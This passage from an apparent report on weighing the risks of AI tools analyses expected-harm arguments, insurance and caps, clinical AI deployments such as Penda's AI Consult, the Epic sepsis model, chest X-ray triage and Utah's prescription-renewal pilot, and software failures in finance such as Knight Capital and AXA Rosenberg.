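Suppose a health service makes 10 million routine decisions a year, and errors in these decisions kill 100 patients. An AI tool would prevent 40 of those deaths but cause 20 others, bringing the total to 80. If every death counts equally, the service should use the tool. If deaths caused by AI count three times as much, the weighted total rises from 100 to 120 and the service should reject it. Using the tool and rejecting it are equally good when an AI-caused death counts twice as much as any other.

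People who want to minimize expected harm argue that the extra weight would lead to 20 more deaths a year. The people who die from a doctor's oversight lose as much as those who die from a software error. Luck largely averages out over millions of small decisions, and the service can keep helping patients after a mistake, so it doesn't need to be as cautious as a firm that one loss could close. Patients who don't know which group they will be in also have a lower risk of death with the tool.

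Others argue that harms deserve extra weight when they are irreversible, concentrated on a few people, or imposed without consent. On this view, a service that adopts the tool exposes 20 people to a fatal error they would otherwise have avoided, and saving 40 different people does not make up for the harm to those 20. Many people also believe that an institution has a stronger duty not to kill patients than to save others. Chakraborty writes that preventing catastrophic errors is more important than small improvements in average accuracy. But someone minimizing expected harm could agree, because the net value formula already counts a death far more heavily than a minor error. The dispute is about whether a death should get further weight because of how it happened.

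One disagreement is factual. Averages are a good guide if the estimate of 20 deaths is reliable and the errors are independent. But if one software update could kill thousands, or nobody knows whether the true number is 20 or 200, caution may also minimize expected harm. The moral disagreements are about whether causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and whether benefits to some patients can outweigh harm to others who did not agree to the risk.

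Irreversibility alone doesn't settle the dispute, since the 40 deaths the tool prevents would be just as irreversible. It is a better argument for introducing the tool gradually, so that the service can learn about the tool's errors before they affect many people.

A stronger objection is that the harm may be concentrated in one group, though the service can sometimes solve this problem without choosing a side. Suppose all 20 added deaths occur among 200,000 patients with a rare condition, while the 40 people saved are outside this group. The tool raises the group's expected deaths from two to 22. If the service can identify these patients, it can keep them on the old system and reduce total deaths to 60. Asking for consent can also help, but only if patients who refuse still get adequate care. If the dispute remains, the approver should report how heavily the added deaths must be weighted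 to reverse the decision.

### Caps, reserves and insurance

A cap limits the largest loss directly. If tool B stopped for the day once its losses reached $20,000, its average loss would fall from $1,000 to $520 per day and its 99% CVaR from $59,000 to $11,000. The firm would no longer need to know how bad an uncapped day could be. However, the cap must work even when the tool's software fails, and stopping the tool may prevent some profitable payments.

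A reserve lets a firm survive a loss that it cannot prevent. Without the cap, the firm would need a reserve of at least $500,000 to survive tool B's worst day. A reserve equal to the $59,000 CVaR would not be enough, because CVaR averages that day with nine much better ones. If holding a reserve costs 8% of its value a year, this one costs $40,000 a year, and the evaluator should subtract that amount from the tool's benefit.

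Insurance spreads losses across many firms. If 1,000 firms each have an independent 1% chance per year of losing $10 million, their insurer can expect to pay about $100 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $31 million. If all 1,000 use the same model and fail together, the insurer could owe $10 billion at once. The Decoder reports a similar point from Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not thousands of related claims caused by an error at a single AI provider.

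Pooling can even increase the risk of a very large loss if losses are heavy-tailed enough. Chen and Wang warn that familiar results about risk can reverse when the average loss is infinite. Suppose two firms have independent losses with a tail index of 0.65 and agree to split them equally. Each firm then pays half of its own losses and half of the other's, and its chance of paying more than any given very large amount rises by about 27%. A cap on each loss removes this problem for large enough pools, which is one reason insurers limit what a policy will pay.

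Many firms may not be insured against AI errors. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reports that an organization whose standard forms many insurers use introduced an optional exclusion this year for losses from generative AI. Cyber, property or professional liability policies may still cover some losses. In November, Lucas (2026) wrote in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading and that most clients had not checked their policies. The head of the insurance broker Marsh has warned that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

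Insurers also lack data on how often AI causes losses and how large those losses are. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends collecting this data and preparing a federal backstop for correlated losses too large for private insurers. A backstop could keep firms solvent after a disaster, but if it were free, firms would have less reason to avoid relying on the same flawed model.

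Researchers have proposed an Agentic Risk Standard to protect people who let AI agents handle their money. Under the standard, described in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the service fee would stay in escrow until the agent had completed the task. Providers would post collateral before their agents could use a customer's funds, and an underwriter could charge a premium and reimburse the customer if something went wrong. The premium depends on the error rate. For a $10,000 currency exchange, the expected payout is $10 if the agent loses everything once in 1,000 transactions and $100 if it does so once in 100. The researchers acknowledge that pricing this risk accurately is the main obstacle.

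These arrangements work best when money can replace what someone lost. A customer who loses $10,000 and promptly gets it back is almost where they started. Compensation can pay for an injured patient's care or support a dead patient's family, but it cannot restore the patient's health or life. A fully insured hospital therefore still has to count the whole harm in L. For fatal errors, it needs limits that prevent harm, such as a maximum dose that the tool cannot exceed, or a staged release that tries a new version in 50 clinics before extending it to the other 950.

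## What clinical deployments show

Clinics and hospitals have tried AI tools that comment on a clinician's plan, tools that interrupt staff with alerts, and tools meant to clear X-rays or renew prescriptions on their own. Most of the good evidence is about common errors, so the rate of severe errors usually has to be inferred.

### Advice in Nairobi

Penda Health, which runs the Kenyan clinics described in earlier sections, introduced a new version of its tool, AI Consult, in January 2025. This version uses GPT-4o to check the record each time a clinician finishes part of it, but the clinician still makes every decision. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow one offers a suggestion that the clinician can open or ignore. A red alert appears in a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

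Penda gave the new version to a random half of the clinicians in 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared the two groups over nearly 40,000 visits between late January and mid-April. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the tool, rated a random sample of 5,666 visits. In the main seven-week period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18.1 visits and one treatment error for every 13.9. OpenAI paid for the study and helped analyse it.

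These figures imply that about 35% of visits without the tool contained a diagnostic error and 57% a treatment error, compared with about 29% and 49% with the tool. If half of all visits contain a treatment error, most of those errors cannot be severe. The study is therefore good evidence that the tool improves ordinary care, but it provides little evidence about p for fatal errors.

The benefit depended on how Penda managed the tool. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4%, and the confidence interval included zero. Clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as the control group, for whom the tool ran silently. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached staff and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. Unresolved red alerts fell to 20% of visits among clinicians with the tool and stayed near 40% in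 the control group. A hospital that used the same software without the coaching might benefit much less.

The tool may also have made visits longer. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with it and 13.0 without it. If the tool caused the whole difference, preventing one treatment error took about 48 minutes of clinicians' time, although the tool also prevented other errors in that time. Using it is worthwhile if the average treatment error does more harm than losing 48 minutes of care for other patients.

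Patients' reports showed no clear difference between the groups. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. More than 60% of patients did not respond. Such calls may also be a poor measure of harm. Patients who received an inappropriate drug were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they were pleased to get the medicine they wanted.

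### Two deaths and a larger trial

Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the study, five about patients in the control group and seven about those in the AI group. Each group had one death. A young adult with chest pain died after seeing a clinician who did not have the tool. The silent version had raised several red alerts recommending a closer look at the heart and lungs. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died. The tool had recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not reliably appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

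In the net value formula, the first death counts toward the baseline. The second counts as a missed benefit, since the tool's advice was apparently right. The tool's own errors, all omissions, appear in three other reports. It did not flag a misdiagnosed ulcer in a child, a drug unsafe in early pregnancy, or a positive test result the clinician had overlooked.

Korom and colleagues found no staff reports of the tool's advice creating a new danger in 20,589 visits. If staff had reported every such case, the rate would be below about 1 in 6,900, but staff reports are rarely that complete.

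The later randomized trial in the same network, discussed in an earlier section, had treatment failure within 14 days as its main outcome. Agweyu and colleagues counted 102 failures among 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 among 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After they adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because clinics contributed very different shares of patients to the two groups. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585.

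The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Expert reviewers did rate the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as better, which confirms the earlier finding that clinicians' recorded decisions improve with AI. Patients in both groups may have recovered at about the same rate because most illnesses in primary care get better under any reasonable treatment.

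Independent reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospitalizations in the trial to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in their abstract, but in their discussion they warn, more accurately, that finding no difference between the two groups is not evidence that they were equally safe. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or referral on arrival, for whom a wrong recommendation is most likely to be fatal.

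Penda did not restrict the tool after either study. The main restriction, that the tool cannot order tests or drugs, was in place from the start.

### Higher accuracy on simulated cases

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, works through simulated cases by asking for information and ordering tests until it settles on a diagnosis. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it was right in 83% of 304 difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

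This is strong evidence that the system is better at finding difficult diagnoses than a physician working alone. It would still be wrong on about 52 of the 304 cases, and the score does not show what would have happened to those patients. If one in 20 of the system's wrong diagnoses led to a fatal treatment, compared with one in 200 of the physicians', 0.85% of the system's patients would die from such treatments and 0.32% of the physicians', although the system is right more than twice as often. There is no evidence for these rates, and the true ones could as easily favour the system, because the accuracy scores are compatible with either result.

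A set of 304 cases is also too small to reveal a rare error. Even if none of the system's answers would have killed anyone, the rule of three would show only that the rate of fatal errors is below about 1 in 100. These cases are unusual by design, so they include few of the healthy or mildly ill people whom an unnecessary biopsy or drug could harm.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with the system and physicians will assess them independently.

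### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can prevent death. The software company Epic, whose records systems many American hospitals use, sells a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score runs from 0 to 100, and the university's hospital alerted staff when a patient's score reached 6.

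In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported far too many of them. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later checked whether the numbers supported the nurses. They compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it:

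| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | More than doubled |

Two weeks later the hospitals had 1,504 alerts per day, 58% more than before the pandemic.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That explains some of the rise in the share of patients with an alert, but not the rise in the total. Even if none of the patients sent home would have triggered an alert, the total would have stayed at 953 a day, for about 14% of the remaining patients. The other 410 daily alerts came from new or sicker patients, from a model that no longer suited the patients it was scoring, or from both. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so they could not separate these causes. They also note that even a correct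 alert may not have helped much, because hospitals' sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection.

The nurses' complaints led to the pause, and neither account describes a preset limit at which the hospital would stop the alerts. The threshold of 6 determined only when the model alerted staff about a patient. Neither account names a replacement.

The hospital probably gave up little. In a 2021 validation study in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from before the pandemic. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, and the model missed 67% of these cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. Clinicians were already treating many of those patients, and the model picked out just 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff received alerts about 38 patients for each one whose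 treatment was late.

These results appeared more than a year after the pause, so they did not cause the decision, but they show that it was reasonable. They also show that the tool missed cases of sepsis. Nurses could notice false alerts, which interrupted their work, but they could not have noticed these misses because a missed case looks the same on the screen as a healthy patient.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. Local training should help with differences between hospitals, but it would not have prepared the model for a new disease that changed a hospital's mix of patients within weeks.

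### X-rays that no radiologist reads

Radiologists spend much of their time on normal chest X-rays. If an AI system could reliably pick out some of the normal ones, it could report them without a radiologist. Clearing an abnormal X-ray would be an error of omission, and the system's influence on the final report would be close to 100% because nobody looks at the image again unless the patient gets worse.

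The number of abnormal X-rays an AI tool misses depends on a setting the hospital chooses. In *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested a commercial tool on X-rays of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. Specialists found that 1,231 were abnormal and 730 were not. A radiologist then graded each miss without knowing whether it came from the AI or the original report. A miss was critical if the radiologist would have phoned the referring doctor at once, checked that somebody had already acted on the finding, or asked explicitly for another scan.

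| Reader and setting | Abnormal X-rays missed | Critical misses | Normal X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, 99.9% sensitivity | 1 | 1 | 24.5% |
| AI, 99.0% sensitivity | About 12 | 1 to 12 | 47.1% |
| AI, 98.0% sensitivity | About 25 | 3 to 14 | 52.7% |
| AI, 95.4% sensitivity | About 57 | About 14 | Not given |
| AI, 87.2% sensitivity | 158 | 27 | Not given |
| Radiologists' reports | 158 | 14 | Not given |

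Sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the reader recognizes as abnormal. The ranges in the table are inferred from the published upper limit of 1.1% and the example images.

The bottom two rows are the study's most useful result for anyone judging a tool by its accuracy. When the AI was set to miss as many abnormal X-rays as the radiologists, it made almost twice as many critical misses. In *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), a press release from RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the study, Plesner suggests that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's condition, which the AI does not know. The AI therefore has to be considerably more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. At 98% sensitivity, it would still clear more than half of the normal X-rays.

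At the 98% setting, the AI missed critical findings in three of the example images: a faint rib fracture, a tumour that looked like a harmless thickening, and a misplaced catheter. The radiologists' reports had also missed the fracture and the catheter. Only the missed tumour would have been an extra harm from using the AI, since the radiologist had sent that patient for a CT scan. Three images are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but an evaluator could compare every critical miss with the radiologist's report.

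An earlier Danish study was even more favourable to AI. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*, the tool recognized 99.8% of critical X-rays as abnormal, compared with 93.5% for the original reports. Its single critical miss was a subtle sign of pneumonia. The original reports therefore missed 6.5% of critical X-rays, which does not contradict the later study's 1.1% because that figure is a share of all abnormal X-rays.

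The mix of patients matters as much as the setting. In the Danish sample, 63% of X-rays were abnormal, so at 98% sensitivity about one in 16 of the X-rays the AI cleared would have been abnormal. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of research on preventive screening, reports that 1% to 20% of X-rays there are abnormal. If 5% were abnormal and the AI performed the same, only about one in 500 cleared X-rays would be abnormal. Screening is therefore the more natural place to start, although early disease may be harder to see.

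Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, ran a commercial tool silently at five British hospital sites. It labelled 20% of X-rays as normal, and experts who reviewed the disagreements found 31 clinically significant misses, an estimated rate of 0.05%. That appears to be a share of all X-rays. Among those the tool cleared, the rate is about one in 400, which is the more useful figure for a hospital deciding whether to stop reading the X-rays it clears. Because the tool ran silently, its mistakes harmed none of the 31 patients.

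Newer systems that write whole reports seem much further from working alone. At a 2026 debate covered by RSNA, a radiologist who had compared four of these systems said that 28% to 67% of their reports were acceptable and 5% to 55% contained invented findings. She also noted that no legal framework assigns responsibility when an AI misses something.

### Fewer readers for mammograms

Breast screening has better evidence because researchers can count interval cancers, which are diagnosed between one screening and the next. Many grow fast, and some were visible on the earlier mammogram.

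The Swedish MASAI trial, whose final results appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026, randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low scores, and two read those with high scores. The interval cancer rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. With AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings.

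The confidence interval for the difference ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about 620 fewer to 320 more per million women. Interval cancers are common enough that the trial could put a useful limit on the harm, which the Kenyan trial could not do for deaths. A radiologist saw every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if the AI cleared low-risk women on its own.

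### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic goes further, with a plan for the chatbot to renew prescriptions before any physician looks at them. The law would normally prevent this, but the state waived its own requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not intend to step in, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Accounts differ on how many renewals physicians must review first. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes physicians reviewing renewals in real time for the first 250 patients and afterwards for the next 1,000. Adam Oskowitz, a Doctronic co-founder, told Fortune (2026) that physicians would review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, and the company would then check a random 10%.

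By the rule of three, 250 renewals without a severe error show only that the rate is below about 1 in 83, and 1,250 show that it is below about 1 in 420. If each of the 190 drugs counted as its own category, there would be 47,500 reviews, and pooling them with no severe errors would lower the bound to about 1 in 16,000. That is still too high for the hypothetical $20 tool, which stops being worth using at one fatal error in 53,000. Pooling would also hide any error specific to one drug.

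The quotas can still help find common faults, and some appeared in the first five months of results. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. When they did not, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate 97% of the time.

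That 97% is easy to misread because a second physician reviewed a renewal only if the first had objected. If each physician objected to 9% of renewals at random, both would object to about 0.8% of them. In fact, both objected to about 3%. So most of the objections look like ordinary disagreement, but some probably reflect real problems with what the AI recommended or the information it had collected. The first physician's objection may also have influenced the second physician.

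The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says that none of the disagreements in the first reports to the state rated worse than "minor-to-moderate risk". An outside team that tried to misuse the system found vulnerabilities, which the office considers unlikely to harm typical users.

Physicians thought the AI had been too cautious in 31% of the cases it passed to them, and Oskowitz said the company could tune it to approve more. That would spare some patients a wait, but it could also lead the AI to renew some prescriptions in the other 69% of cases, where physicians agreed it should not. A retuned AI should therefore be treated as a new version, and the old results should count only partly toward its evaluation.

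The state set its main restrictions before launch. The AI cannot start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance, and Doctronic also excluded injectable drugs. These exclusions prevent some of the errors that would cause the largest losses, without requiring an estimate of how likely those errors are.

In April, the state's medical licensing board, which had learned of the pilot only after launch, asked for its immediate suspension. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*. The state kept the pilot running, set up a working group with the board and began an independent review of the results. Its reply was a good answer for the first phase but does not address the later ones, in which physicians usually would not see a mistaken renewal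 at all, and would otherwise see it only after the AI had sent it.

### Reports about surgical devices

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, which take place close to the brain and the arteries that supply it. Its maker added AI in 2021. In February 2026, Reuters reported that the FDA had received fewer than ten reports of malfunctions or injuries in the roughly three years before that change and at least 100 in the years after it. At least ten of the reports involved injured patients, including two who had strokes after damage to an artery.

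In most of the injury reports, the system allegedly showed an instrument in the wrong place. That would be a severe error of commission with high influence, because a surgeon who cannot see the instrument's tip has little to check the screen against. But the reports are unconfirmed, and the company that now owns the device says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury.

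The rise from fewer than ten reports to 100 doesn't prove that the AI caused the injuries, because surgeons may have used the device far more often after 2021 and can damage an artery even when the navigation works perfectly. To show that the AI was at fault, investigators would need to compare the instrument's position on the screen with its true position, then find out whether the older software would have made the same mistake. To show that the device does more harm than good, they would also need the number of operations and the injury rate without it. The reports are a good reason to get this information quickly, since each further operation could repeat the error.

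### What prompted the restrictions

| System | Limit on its use | What prompted the limit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Consult, Kenya | Clinicians make every decision | Design choice before launch |
| MAI-DxO | No clinical use yet | Lack of evidence from patients |
| Epic Sepsis Model, Michigan | Alerts paused in April 2020 | Nurses' complaints about workload |
| Chest X-ray tools, Denmark and Britain | Tested without affecting care | Research design |
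| Doctronic, Utah | Drug exclusions and full physician review in the first phase | Precaution before launch |

None of these limits followed a measured rise in severe harm. The suspension of Cruise's taxis, described earlier, comes closest to a response to a single event, but that case was not clinical.

One reason is that severe harm is hard to measure, even in a trial as large as the Kenyan one. A hospital that waited for a statistically clear increase in deaths would usually wait far too long, so precaution before launch makes sense. But precaution also means that patients who would have benefited from the tool go without it or wait longer for it.

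Staff notice extra workload much sooner than harm, and at Michigan it led to a sensible decision within weeks. But workload is a poor substitute for measuring harm, because nurses will complain about a tool that raises too many alerts but not about one that makes their shifts easier by raising too few. The sepsis model missed 1,709 cases in the Michigan validation data, and none of them would have given a nurse a reason to ask for a pause.

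## What failures and controls in finance show

Failures in finance are easier to reconstruct than clinical harm because trading firms and banks measure their losses in money and regulators publish detailed accounts of the worst ones. However, most of the well-documented cases involve conventional software or statistical models, not modern AI.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a fault in an order router nearly destroyed Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the US Securities and Exchange Commission's case against Knight.

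The fault came from a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold as many shares as the customer wanted. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

In July 2012, Knight updated the router for a new New York Stock Exchange programme. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the yes-or-no setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check.

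From 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept trading after filling each order. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

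Engineers searched for the fault while the router continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven good servers. Power Peg was still on those servers, so new orders started it there too.

Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. The often-quoted $440 million is the loss Knight announced the next day (Popper, 2012, *The New York Times*).

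The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop the router. Senior staff saw the position growing on a monitoring screen that showed no limits, raised no alarms and lagged when trading was heavy. The next table shows estimates of how much Knight would have saved by stopping earlier, assuming that the positions grew at a steady rate and that Knight would have lost the same 6.9% of their total value whenever it stopped.

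| When the router stops | Unwanted positions | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the $2 million limit, after about a second | $2 million | $140,000 |
| After 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| After 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| After 45 minutes, as happened | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

Smaller positions would probably have been cheaper to unwind, so the true savings may have been larger. A $2 million limit might have stopped legitimate trading on a busy day, because the account held other positions, but even a limit 50 times as high would have stopped the router in under a minute.

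Knight's router was conventional automation that followed fixed instructions and did not learn from data, so the incident is no evidence of how often AI models make mistakes. It is relevant to AI because most of the loss depended on what happened after the first mistake. The router's influence was close to 100%, and it acted faster than people could diagnose the problem. An AI trading agent connected to the same router would have lacked the same limits. Its engineers might also have had more trouble finding the fault, since a learned model may contain no single faulty line of code.

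Knight had an earlier, smaller warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote live prices, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC criticized this narrow response. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their access to markets.

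### Cancelling mistaken trades

Exchanges can cancel some trades made at clearly wrong prices, which would have reduced Knight's loss. Over the following weekend, Knight unsuccessfully asked the SEC for relief from many of its mistaken trades, according to Lincoln Daily News (2012). The Trade's *Prevention better than the cure for US equity markets* reports that only six of about 148 affected stocks qualified for cancellation.

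The rules compared each trade with the price that had triggered a circuit breaker, a temporary halt after a sharp move. A trade qualified if it was at least 10% away from that price for shares worth up to $25, 5% for shares worth $25 to $50, and 3% for more expensive shares. Most of Knight's trades didn't qualify, even though 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while its router was trading.

Goldman Sachs recovered much more after a software error on 20 August 2013. One of its systems held offers to trade options and was supposed to send them to an exchange only when they matched a customer's order. A configuration error turned them into live orders and priced them all at $1. The SEC (2015) reports that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders before the market opened, and that about 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

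The exchanges later cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices. Stempel reported for Reuters that Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million without these corrections. The corrections therefore removed about 92% of the potential loss. Goldman also paid $7 million to settle the SEC's case.

Goldman had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing orders when there were too many. But SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. Stempel reports that the employee who did so believed he had the authority and that nobody objected. An automatic stop is much less useful if a person can remove it without finding out what triggered it.

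The two firms' losses differed so much partly because they traded under different cancellation rules. A $1 price is also obviously wrong for many options, while most of Knight's trades were close enough to market prices that other traders had no reason to suspect a mistake.

Some observers argued that more flexible rules on cancelling trades would have spared Knight an emergency rescue. The argument against flexibility is that cancelling a trade takes it away from someone who may have made it in good faith. Analysts quoted by The Trade also doubted that regulators could agree on when to make exceptions. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, said there was no good reason to "socialize the losses" of Knight's technology mistakes, according to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*. Knight's shareholders lost 70% of their equity in the firm, and a group of other firms rescued it.

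Schapiro's position is more convincing as a general rule, because firms would have less reason to prevent trading errors if regulators rescued them from the consequences.

A firm evaluating a trading tool should therefore be cautious about subtracting possible cancellations from L. Suppose an error would cost $38 million if the exchanges corrected the trades and $500 million if they didn't. Even with a 90% chance of correction, the expected loss is about $84 million, more than twice the $38 million loss. The firm's reserves would still need to cover $500 million.

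### A 98% failure rate from one loss

The Knight incident also appears in Srivastava and Sah's paper on automation risk, as an illustration of their three-part formula. They set Knight's loss equal to the product of the probability of failure, an automation level of 0.9 and an estimated maximum exposure of $500 million:

$440 million ≈ P(F) × 0.9 × $500 million

This gives a failure probability of about 98% per software release. But the left side of the formula should be the average loss over all releases, including those that caused no loss. Srivastava and Sah used the loss from a single release, chosen because it failed. If Knight had made 99 other releases without a loss, the average would have been $4.4 million and the same calculation would have given 0.98%. One failure shows that the probability is above zero, but it is not enough to choose between these two figures.

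Small changes to the inputs also raise the probability of failure above 100%, which is impossible. Using the SEC's loss figure of $460 million gives 102%. In their lending example, Srivastava and Sah assume that 85% of failures cause harm at an automation level of 0.9. Using 85% here, with the original loss, gives 104%.

The mistake affects how much a firm should spend on prevention. Srivastava and Sah suppose that better oversight would have cut the share of failures that cause harm from 90% to 15%. At a failure probability of 98%, this saves about $368 million per release, so oversight costing $1 million to $5 million a year seems clearly worth buying. At 0.98%, it saves about $3.7 million per release. The oversight may still be worth buying, especially if a failure could close the firm, but that now depends on how many releases the firm makes each year.

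A firm can estimate the probability that a release will cause a serious failure by counting its releases as well as its failures. By the rule of three, it would need about 300 similar releases without such a failure to show that the rate is below 1%.

### Investment models that were wrong for months

AXA Rosenberg managed money with a computer model that chose investments largely without human involvement. In April 2007, the firm introduced a new version of the part that measured risk. Some of the risk figures were decimals and others percentages, and the program that built the portfolios failed to convert them to the same scale. For example, a 5% risk written as 0.05 would count for only a hundredth of what it should if the program read it as 0.05%.

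According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the error effectively removed the model's protection against risks common to many shares, such as a downturn in one industry. It affected 608 of 1,421 client portfolios and caused about $217 million in losses. Simulations before launch had not revealed it, and nobody independently checked the programmers' code.

An employee found the error in June 2009, 26 months after the launch, while comparing the model with a newer version. The employee wanted to fix it immediately, but a senior official told staff to keep quiet and wait. The firm corrected the error between September and November and told clients the following April. Clients had already complained that their portfolios held too much in certain industries, and the firm had blamed poor results on market volatility.

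The firm and its affiliates agreed to repay clients $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty. The SEC (2011) identified the official as Barr Rosenberg, the firm's co-founder, who paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the securities industry. The earlier order attributes the $217 million to the error, although the SEC's announcement could be read as attributing all of it to Rosenberg's concealment. The error had been causing losses for two years before he learned of it, and his delay added to them.

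Slow losses like these are hard to detect from investment results. Suppose a fault lowers a portfolio's return by 0.1 percentage points a month, while the return normally varies around its benchmark with a standard deviation of 1 point. For the average shortfall to reach twice its standard error, an evaluator needs

n = (2 × 1 / 0.1)² = 400 months

or about 33 years of independent monthly results. Looking at more portfolios helps less than it seems to, because the same model runs them all. It would be much quicker to test whether the model responds properly to a known risk, for instance by doubling the risk of one industry and checking that the model buys less of it.

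The SEC (2025) found that employees at the investment firm Two Sigma had recognized a weakness in its models by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023. Global Trading's *Two Sigma fined US$90m by SEC over trading model scandal* explains that too many employees could change the settings of live models. A senior engineer called this dangerous in January 2022. Later that year, an employee accidentally overwrote several models' settings. Staff reversed the changes before the market opened, and the firm restricted access.

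A researcher at Two Sigma made unauthorized changes to 14 live models between November 2021 and August 2023. According to Charltons Quantum, some funds made $400 million more than they otherwise would have, and others made $165 million less. The firm repaid the $165 million and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties. In September 2025, federal prosecutors charged a former Two Sigma researcher with secretly manipulating models to increase his own pay (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors*, 2025).

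The changes gained clients $235 million overall, but the clients who lost money did not share in the other clients' gains. Monitoring has to cover each fund separately, because the total doesn't show those losses. The case doesn't show how often models fail by themselves, because a person changed these models.

| Firm | How long the fault affected trading | Early warning | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
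| Knight | About 45 minutes | Emails 89 minutes before the market opened | Over $460 million |
| Goldman Sachs | Minutes after the market opened | Circuit breakers blocked orders | $38 million |
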